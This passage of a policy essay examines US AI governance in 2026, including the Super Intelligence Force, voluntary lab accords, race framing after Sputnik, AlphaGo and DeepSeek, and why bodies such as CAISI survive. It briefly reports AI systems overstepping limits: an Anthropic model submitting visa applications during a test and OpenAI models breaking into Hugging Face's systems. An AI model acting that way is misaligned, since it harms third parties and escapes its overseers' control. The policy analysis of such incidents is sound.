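Trump said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Five days later he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, identified its heads as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Clayton is chair, and Ferguson, the defence official Emil Michael and Scott Kupor are vice-chairs. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), one of the force's aims was to prevent too much regulation.

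The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. The June order did not include the control of models, which was probably added because of the summer's incidents.

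Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The Super Intelligence Force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the leaders' warning to companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the leaders did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, so it is unclear what they would do to a company that reported late.

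The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
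| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Most of these deadlines are for starting work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

The meeting also dealt with a newer worry, AI companies' recent discoveries that affect cryptography (the methods that keep data secret). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that officials and companies repeated the government's view that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Within two months, then, the task force had become a place to discuss the next shock, which is useful even without legal powers.

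### Oversight or self-regulation?

Whether these measures amount to oversight depends partly on what happens when a company refuses to cooperate.

| Measure | What developers should do | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Let the government test models | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Give up to 30 days of early access | No legal penalty, and no licence to withhold |
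| White House accord | Establish four layers of control | No stated consequences |
| Super Intelligence Force | Report incidents promptly | A warning, but no new rules by December |

On this evidence, the federal system is self-regulation. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports safety advocates' objection that "morally binding" does not mean enforceable. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get.

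Others see more value in it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers a self-regulatory standard a positive step in many ways in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Daws (2026) says in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may go further and let the industry set up its own standards body. Just Security thinks the June order built a "sturdy foundation" for a compulsory system, because a regulator would first need a test that shows when a model has become dangerous. It wants the government to make the review binding.

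The government also has influence that the table leaves out. It is a large customer, and it had already shown with the "supply chain risk" label that it would punish a company it disagreed with. OpenAI and Anthropic did as it asked in September's dispute over British testing. A company that depends on the administration's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Ferguson's commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that advertised an audit it never had might face a case under existing law.

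Informal pressure is a poor substitute for legal power. Officials can apply it to one company and spare another, leaving courts little to review. Critics quoted in Platformer feared that the administration would hold back models whose answers it considered "woke", or demand favours in return for approval. The confidential framework makes such abuse harder to detect. Pressure also works only while officials care about the subject.

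The quality of the audits will matter too. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and the accord does not require them to publish the results. An auditor who found a serious fault could tell the board, but the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government a way to stop a release.

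The federal government can therefore see more of what AI companies are doing than it could in early 2026, but it still cannot make them stop. No federal measure from 2026 carries even a small fine like California's. As of 6 December, the six companies' pledges were still voluntary, and the first deadline was 31 December.

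## Whether rivalry produces acceleration instead of safety

In May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of his AI order, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend.

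People who see a shock as part of a rivalry take it as proof that a competitor is ahead, so they see lack of speed as the problem. Trump's version was milder because he thought the United States was winning, but he still saw anything that might slow American companies down as a problem.

Several researchers expect this frame to lead to institutions that promote acceleration, and to make safety institutions harder to create or keep. They reason that officials who believe their country is too slow will look for proposals that promise speed. People who want a research programme can offer that, while people who want tests or limits seem to be proposing further delay.

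In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that talk of a race, as well as an actual race, could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win. He thinks any lead gained this way would soon disappear, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But a government whose rival is that close may feel even less able to slow down.

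### The missile gap

Framing a situation as a rivalry does the most damage when the rival's lead is imaginary. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) gives the "missile gap" as an example. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the research institute RAND, read secret forecasts of several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961 and did not join RAND's pension plan, because he doubted he would live to collect the money.

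In 1961 American intelligence counted four Soviet missiles, while the United States had about forty. The Army and Navy had doubted claims that the Soviet Union was ahead, but officials had sidelined their objections. Belfield and Ruhl conclude that the American build-up was unnecessary and that it hastened the point at which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

The missile gap does not explain the whole build-up, since the United States had already made its Atlas missile a top priority in 1955. The rivalry also did not prevent all work on safety. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to find ways of limiting the same weapons.

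Belfield and Ruhl also accept that some races are real, and that people can be right to race given the evidence they have. Their other example is the atomic bomb. Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942, but the scientists who urged the United States to build a bomb could not have known that.

Even a real rival does not always make a government reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* formally models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a state that is behind deploys early if the two sides are very hostile and it is fairly close to the leader. It waits if hostility is only moderate or if it is far behind.

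An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state that is behind its rival can use a risky system early, with a 10% chance of an accident that would lose it 100 points. If there is no accident, it either overtakes the rival and gains 10 points, or stays behind and loses 50 points if the rival is very hostile and 5 if it is not. A state that waits is certain to stay behind.

| Rival | Chance of overtaking if no accident | Average result of acting early | Result of waiting |
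|---|---|---|---|
| Very hostile | 50% | −28 | −50 |
| Very hostile | 5% | −52 | −50 |
| Moderately hostile | 50% | −8 | −5 |

Only the state in the top row should gamble. Framing the situation as a rivalry leads officials to believe that their state is in that row, so it matters a lot whether they are right.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's best player, in China. On 20 July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan. The government aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion (DigiChina's English *Full Translation*, 2017).

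Two professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats played a role in the plan, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that they called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment". Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, used the same phrase in an extract on the Asia Society's website.

Much of the plan was older, however. Ding lists a 2015 initiative to spread the internet through the economy, which officials soon linked to AI, and a robotics plan from April 2016. In February 2017, before the match against Ke Jie, the government added "AI 2.0" to its list of scientific megaprojects, which receive substantial funding.

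Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had made the case for this project the year before, in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). He mentioned the shock of AlphaGo but based his argument mainly on the growth of data and sensors and on China's need for better cities, factories and hospitals. He also counted Japan's Fifth Generation project among the field's failures, and concluded that software should lead and hardware should support it.

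The Ministry of Science and Technology had its own reasons to push for a plan. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Creemers, Triolo and colleagues write that the ministry was losing influence and that the plan gave it a new office to promote AI. They also warn against comparing the plan to the Moon landing, because it was a long wish list with no single goal. AlphaGo probably helped the ministry and the engineers get attention for proposals they already had.

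China's plan only partly fits the argument about rivalry. The government called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage". But it also aimed to have its first AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI's security, by 2025, so the officials who wrote the plan evidently did not think they had to choose between acceleration and safety. By 2025 China did have binding rules on chatbots. The plan was still mainly for acceleration, because its goals for industry were much more precise than those for safety, with output targets in yuan for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

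### DeepSeek's model and American science

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's o1, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".

The surprise at R1 was partly mistaken. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* cites later analysis suggesting that R1's performance was predictable from existing trends, and notes that people still dispute the model's training cost.

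David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to revoke President Biden's AI order. Sacks was using the rivalry to justify a decision Trump had made before the shock.

Sputnik led to a surge of public money for science. The economist Alex Tabarrok pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* that the opposite was happening after R1. Trump proposed to cut the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by nearly 40% and that of the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 56%. Tabarrok also complained of tariffs, attacks on universities and the departure of foreign scientists.

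Congress refused most of the cuts. For 2026 it gave the NSF about $8.75 billion, roughly 3% less than the year before, and raised the NIH's budget slightly, to about $48.7 billion. DeepSeek probably had little to do with this, because medical research has long had support from both parties. American science avoided a collapse in funding but got nothing like the growth that followed Sputnik.

One reason may be that companies now do so much of the research. Tabarrok notes that the largest technology firms spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the whole federal government does. A government that wants faster AI progress can therefore try to help these firms instead of paying scientists. The administration did this in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for fewer rules and quicker approval of data centres.

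Others wanted to slow China down, and after R1 several analysts argued that the United States should tighten the export controls that had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. The simple argument about rivalry leaves out the possibility that a country that fears falling behind will try to hold its rival back as well as speed up. Rules that hold a rival back don't necessarily make anyone's AI safer.

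DeepSeek also prompted testing by the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The testing was useful, but it covered a competitor's products, and the result suited the administration.

### The Genesis Mission and AI talent schemes

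On 24 November 2025, ten months after R1, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The order described the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The energy secretary, Chris Wright, also compared it to the Apollo Moon landings.

The order required the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and train models on the data. The department had 270 days to show the platform working on at least one problem. Since the order could not appropriate money, the programme depended on existing budgets and whatever Congress chose to add. The department already had the laboratories and supercomputers, and in 2024 it had proposed a similar programme under another name.

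The Genesis Mission is clearly an acceleration institution, and its supporters justified it by citing a race for technological dominance. But it is hard to link to one shock. By late 2025 American politicians had been talking about an AI race with China for eight years and no longer needed a new event to bring it up.

The Trump administration used similar language for its training schemes. In April 2025 Trump created a White House task force on AI education, with the stated aim of keeping the United States a global leader in the technology. In December the government announced the US Tech Force, which was to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years. Both are far smaller than the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Between the two announcements, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use to work in the United States. A government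 that only wanted to win a race for talent would not have imposed that fee, so rivalry competes with other motives, such as limiting immigration.

### The objection to the Sputnik label

Chinese state media reject the comparison with Sputnik. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) argues that the comparison implies a shift of power and justifies confrontation between blocs. According to the article, DeepSeek's work is meant for civilian industry and for sharing with other countries, whereas the Cold War rivals kept their best technology to themselves.

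The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, and the claim that China does not compete is hard to reconcile with what the government said in 2017. Chinese advisers had also applied the Sputnik label to AlphaGo. But the objection is right that calling a product a "Sputnik moment" assumes that there is a race and that the other side knows about it.

Many Western researchers doubt that the United States and China are in a race, at least towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* says the story of a race for global dominance is in significant respects "a fiction", and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An article in The Wire China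 makes the same point about AGI, and adds that China is keen to cooperate on risks.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* has the most detail. China's main AI strategy, called AI+, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The magazine also repeats a story from *The New Yorker* that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. (The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not independent support for his argument.)

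None of this proves that China will stay out of such a race. Intentions can change quickly, and several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues worry that by racing, the United States could provoke the competition it is trying to win. They also warn that both countries could lose control of what they build, a danger that earlier arms races did not have.

Talk of a race may already have weakened support for safety rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. A year later, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the American action plan, which opened by declaring a race for dominance, made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China.

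### Safety work that came out of rivalry

Some safety work has nevertheless grown out of competition between states. ARPA developed ways to detect nuclear tests and later paid to set up CERT. In 2026, officials who had dismissed AI safety revived model testing once they saw it as a matter of national security.

A defender of the argument can reply that these were by-products. Nobody founded ARPA to check treaties, and CERT came 31 years after Sputnik, in response to a worm written by an American student. At most, CERT shows that an acceleration institution may have money and experts available when somebody else needs them.

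Such work often protects the public as well as the state, so the same defender might make a weaker reply by saying that it protects only the state. The test ban that ARPA's satellites supported also reduced radioactive fallout, and a power station that resists foreign hackers can keep supplying everyone with electricity. But security officials do choose which harms to look for. Executive Order 14409, for example, leaves out discrimination, lost jobs and chatbots' effects on their users.

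These cases suggest, more narrowly, that fear of falling behind a rival makes speed attractive, while fear of what a rival might do can make protections such as tests, inspections and limits attractive. The first fear led to the Moon programme, and the second helped secure funding for detecting nuclear tests. Both fears affected the order that Trump postponed in May 2026. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the order to worries about cybersecurity.

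Using rivalry as a motive may also have practical advantages. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done" was an open secret in Washington. She meant it as a criticism, but the same tactic could help fund a testing laboratory. CAISI survived the change of government in 2025 with a mandate built around national security, and it might well have closed if it had kept talking about safety in general. The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further, arguing in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable.

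In funding terms, this benefit has been limited. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, more than double its request three years earlier, and supporters of the spending often cited China. The request was about 180 times what Congress gave the AI Safety Institute that year. Rivalry may be why Washington funds testing, but Britain has funded a much larger institute without being in such a rivalry.

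### The cases compared

The table classifies each shock by the main frame that politicians and experts gave it, and each response by its main task.

| Shock | Main frame | What followed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik (1957) | Rivalry | ARPA, NASA, education act | Acceleration |
| Fifth Generation project (1981) | Rivalry | Four research programmes and an antitrust law | Acceleration |
| *WarGames* and the 414s (1983) | Vulnerability | Security directive, computer-crime and security laws | Safety |
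| Morris worm (1988) | Vulnerability | CERT | Safety |
| Dolly (1997) | Ethics | Bans in some states and countries | Safety |
| AlphaGo (2016–17) | Rivalry and economic growth | China's AI plan | Acceleration, with some safety goals |
| Gene-edited babies (2018) | Ethics | Chinese criminal law and hospital rules | Safety |
| ChatGPT (2022), United States | Several at once | AI Safety Institute, state laws | Safety |
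| ChatGPT, Britain | Competitiveness, then extinction risk | Taskforce, then testing institute | Acceleration, then safety |
| ChatGPT, EU and China | Risks to users, society or the state | Rules on models and chatbots | Safety |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Rivalry | No new body clearly due to it | Neither |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | Vulnerability and national security | Executive Order 14409 | Safety |
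| No single shock (2025) | Rivalry | Genesis Mission | Acceleration |

Three of the four shocks framed as rivalry led mainly to acceleration, and none of the four led directly to a new safety institution. The six productive shocks not framed as rivalry led mainly to safety institutions. If the framing made no difference, there would be a 1 in 84 chance that the three acceleration cases among the nine productive shocks were exactly the three framed as rivalry.

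That figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. There are only nine cases, and people remember these shocks partly because of what followed them. The cases are not independent, since American officials facing Japan and China had Sputnik in mind. Identifying the frames also depends partly on judgement, and the evidence for them often comes from the same speeches that justified the new institutions, so some of the match is circular.

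The event itself may also matter more than how people frame it. Catching up is a natural response to a foreign satellite, as repair is to a computer worm, however people describe the event. Separating the two effects would require the same event under different frames, and Britain in 2023 comes closest. Its taskforce moved from acceleration to safety after prominent people began to describe AI as a threat to humanity, although the technology had hardly changed. This supports the idea that how people define a problem determines which solution they choose, but it is one case, and the same change brought in new people with their own plans.

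Several responses fit neither type well. The 1958 education act provided loans to students of any subject, and the 1984 antitrust law only made joint research less risky. Export controls are meant to slow a rival. The Super Intelligence Force has to both study the dangers of AI and prevent too much regulation.

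## Why some of these institutions last

Downs thought that the bodies governments create while the public is alarmed almost always persist. Whether he was right depends on what counts as persisting. A public body has a name, a staff and budget, a task, legal power, and a degree of independence from the government of the day, and it can keep some of these and lose others.

### One American institute under three names

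The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". A bill in Congress would rename it again.

CAISI's budget has survived but not grown. Congress gave the centre $10 million in 2024 and up to $10 million for 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. One took the job in April and lost it within days, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that the head of NIST, the parent agency, took over as acting director. The centre still had no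 permanent head in November.

The work has mostly continued. The institute tested unreleased models with the British under its first name and evaluated DeepSeek's models under its second. According to NIST, CAISSI was inviting comments in December 2026 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do on their own. But the centre's remit has changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* limits the safety work to "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also gives the centre the job of assessing foreign competitors and guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

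There was no legal power to lose, because the institute could never require a company to hand over a model.

The centre's independence seems to have suffered most. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. ABC News reports that critics fear officials could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

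### How often agencies die

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman published the best-known argument that government agencies last in 1976. He compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. But this method misses every agency founded after 1923 and abolished before 1973. A New Deal office that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943, for example, appears on neither list. Kaufman admitted that his sample favoured continuity.

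Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following every agency from its creation. Lewis used the same government handbook as Peters and Hogwood, left out advisory bodies, and found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had died. Lewis gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

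Part of the disagreement is about what counts as death. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Peters and Hogwood would call many of these deaths successions. Kaufman and Lewis agree that the government seldom gives up an activity. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to do the remaining work. CAISI would still be alive under Lewis's rule because it has never left NIST.

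Lewis then estimated what affects the hazard rate, the chance that an agency dies in a given year if it has survived until then. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to die as those created by executive action.

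In an invented example, an agency created by executive action has a 4% chance of being shut down each year under a friendly president, so it has a 72% chance of surviving eight years. Under an unfriendly president, that chance falls to 58%. A similar agency created by statute has an 85% chance of surviving eight years under a friendly president and a 76% chance under an unfriendly one. The statute would therefore improve the agency's odds slightly more than a friendly president would.

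However, the statute may not be the only cause. Congress is more likely to pass a law for a task that many people support, and the same support could protect the agency later. Kaufman had found no difference between the two kinds of agency.

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 bodies that the US government created under similar conditions in President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Only 16 were left in 2007. Those created by law lasted 36.9 years on average, and those created by executive or departmental order 8.5 years. But only eight were created by order, and the eight emergency relief bodies also averaged about 8.5 years, so temporary work may explain some of the difference. A president and Congress from the founders' own party, the Democrats, abolished 83% of the bodies that died.

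Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that an agency's risk of termination peaks about five years after it starts work. The AI institutes founded in 2023 will reach that age in 2028.

### Who would miss it

In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik examined what happened to American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other areas after they became law. The reforms that lasted had broken up the alliance of officials and interest groups behind the old policy and changed the politics of the issue.

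In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik explained how a new policy can last. Some groups start to benefit from the policy and defend it. Companies and households make investments that only pay off if it continues, such as building a factory to use a subsidy. Meanwhile, its opponents lose members or start to disagree with each other. A later government that dislikes the policy may then find it too difficult to reverse.

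These institutions do not last automatically. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, point out that opponents can repeal a law, cut off its funding or pass another law that makes it meaningless. President Obama's health law, the Affordable Care Act, survived a decade of attacks and kept much of its task, but it lost its requirement to buy insurance and several of its main controls on costs.

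Patashnik expects the most trouble for policies whose benefits are spread thinly and whose costs fall heavily on a few groups. He gives the example of health regulations that few people notice or campaign for because they only slightly reduce the spread of a disease. AI safety institutions are in a similar position, because everyone gains a little from a test that prevents an accident, while a handful of companies bear the cost. An acceleration institution, by contrast, has contractors, researchers and students who know what they would lose if it closed.

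### The main institutions compared

Months run from the shock to the signing of the law or order, or to the body's announcement or opening.

| Institution and shock | Months | Legal basis | Power to compel | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee (Sputnik) | 2 | President's decision | None | Abolished under Nixon |
| ARPA (Sputnik) | 4 | Defense secretary's directive | Over military space projects, briefly | Active as DARPA, with other tasks |
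| NASA (Sputnik) | 10 | Statute | None over the public | Active |
| Education act's student loans (Sputnik) | 11 | Statute | Over participating colleges | No new loans since 2017 |
| MCC (Fifth Generation) | 15 | Private consortium | None | Dissolved |
| Alvey Programme (Fifth Generation) | 15 to 26 | Departmental budgets | None | Ended in the late 1980s |
| Strategic Computing (Fifth Generation) | 26 | Defence appropriations | None | Ended in the early 1990s |
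| Antitrust law for joint research (Fifth Generation) | 36 | Statute | None (limits damages) | In force |
| NSDD-145 (*WarGames*) | 15 | Presidential directive | Over federal agencies | Replaced in 1990, but a successor committee remains |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*WarGames* and the 414s) | 40 | Statute | Criminal penalties | In force, much extended |
| CERT (Morris worm) | 1 | Pentagon funding | None | Active |
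| Chinese crime of implanting edited embryos (gene-edited babies) | 25 | Statute | Prison | In force |
| Biden's reporting duty (ChatGPT) | 11 | Executive order | Over some developers | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute (ChatGPT) | 11 | Executive decision | None | Active as CAISSI |
| British AI Safety Institute (ChatGPT) | 11 | Ministers' decision | None | Active as the AI Security Institute |
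| EU rules on general-purpose models (ChatGPT) | 18 | EU regulation | Fines and withdrawal of models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (ChatGPT) | 34 | Statute | Fines | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 (Claude Mythos) | 2 | Executive order | Over federal agencies | In force |

None of the four quickest responses was based on a statute, and every statute took about ten months or longer. If Lewis is right, the bodies that governments can set up while people are still alarmed are also the easiest to abolish.

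### Four explanations

**A statute** may help a measure last, because a president cannot repeal it alone. Of the measures from before 2000, three of the four with their own statute still exist, compared with two of the seven without one. This comparison overstates the effect of statutes, since Alvey and Strategic Computing were programmes with budgets planned for only a few years. None of the six people who have become president since 1986 could have ended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act alone, whereas Trump ended Biden's reporting duty, which had no statute, on his first day back in office. ARPA is an exception, because it began with a directive and has outlived most of what Congress created in the same year. The 1958 education act's graduate fellowships had a statute, but Congress stopped authorising them after about fifteen years.

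A statute also protects some of the five things better than others. In 1995 a new Republican majority refused to fund the US Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. Such a law would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself stop the White House from supervising its staff.

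Some of these institutions last because they have a constituency that benefits from them. The student loans of 1958 are the clearest example. Lending continued for about fifty years after its planned end, probably because students and colleges had come to rely on the money. Contractors and the places where they work protect NASA in a similar way. After the attempt to cut the agency's 2026 budget failed, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposed giving it $24.9 billion for the following year.

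The British companies and universities that Alvey funded also had an interest in continuing it, but they did not get a successor on the scale they wanted. Their support was not enough when the government could let the programme run out.

The industry that a safety institution tests may be its most likely source of political support. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. A company may want a respected tester to vouch for its models, or one federal process instead of many state ones. That support could keep the centre open, but it would also make it harder for the centre to publish embarrassing findings.

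Finding a second task can help an institution last after its first one fades. ARPA lost the space programme and survived on other work, such as missile defence and computing. Boin and colleagues also conclude from the New Deal bodies that the capacity to adapt matters as much as clever design. But Strategic Computing also found a second task, fast numerical computing, and still ended within a few years. The difference may be that ARPA was an organisation whose staff could look for new work, while Strategic Computing was a budget inside an organisation, and nobody needed to keep its label when the work changed.

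**Repeated shocks** may help an institution last. NASA fits this explanation because most of its early growth came after the Soviet Union put a person into space in 1961. New shocks can also revive proposals in Congress. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal AI bill, and for new language in it on containing models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he wanted the vote in September.

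Biden's reporting duty is a counterexample, since it ended after fifteen months even though stronger models kept arriving throughout. Repeated shocks have not helped CAISSI much either. After Mythos, the president gave the main role in judging models to the National Security Agency, and after the summer's incidents he created the Super Intelligence Force. A government under pressure to do something new may prefer founding another body to strengthening the one it has.

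The evidence is strongest for a statute, because Lewis tested that factor using data on hundreds of agencies. The evidence for the other three factors comes mostly from single cases. The four also overlap, since a body with a constituency can ask Congress for a statute, and a new shock can give a body a second task.

### Lasting and succeeding

An institution can survive by giving up its founding purpose. An agency that never annoys anyone powerful has few enemies, so its survival may be a sign that it does little. On this view, the AI Safety Institute survived 2025 because it agreed to stop talking about safety in general, and by late 2026 it was giving up its independence to survive. A weak institution can also do harm if politicians point to it as proof that someone is already dealing with the problem.

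An institution's staff, money and facilities can be useful in the next policy window, whatever happened to its original purpose. NACA, the old aviation committee, had researchers ready when Congress wanted a space agency in 1958. DARPA had money and a research centre available when the Morris worm spread. When the Trump administration decided in May 2026 to test models after all, CAISI already had agreements with two leading companies and staff who knew how to run the tests. If the administration had closed the institute in 2025, it would first have had to hire such staff.

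This works best for things that take years to rebuild, such as experienced testers and companies' willingness to share unreleased models. A name and a budget line are much easier to replace. It also depends on staff staying, and ABC News reports that CAISI has been losing people. If its best testers leave for the companies, the centre could still exist when the next shock comes but have little to offer.
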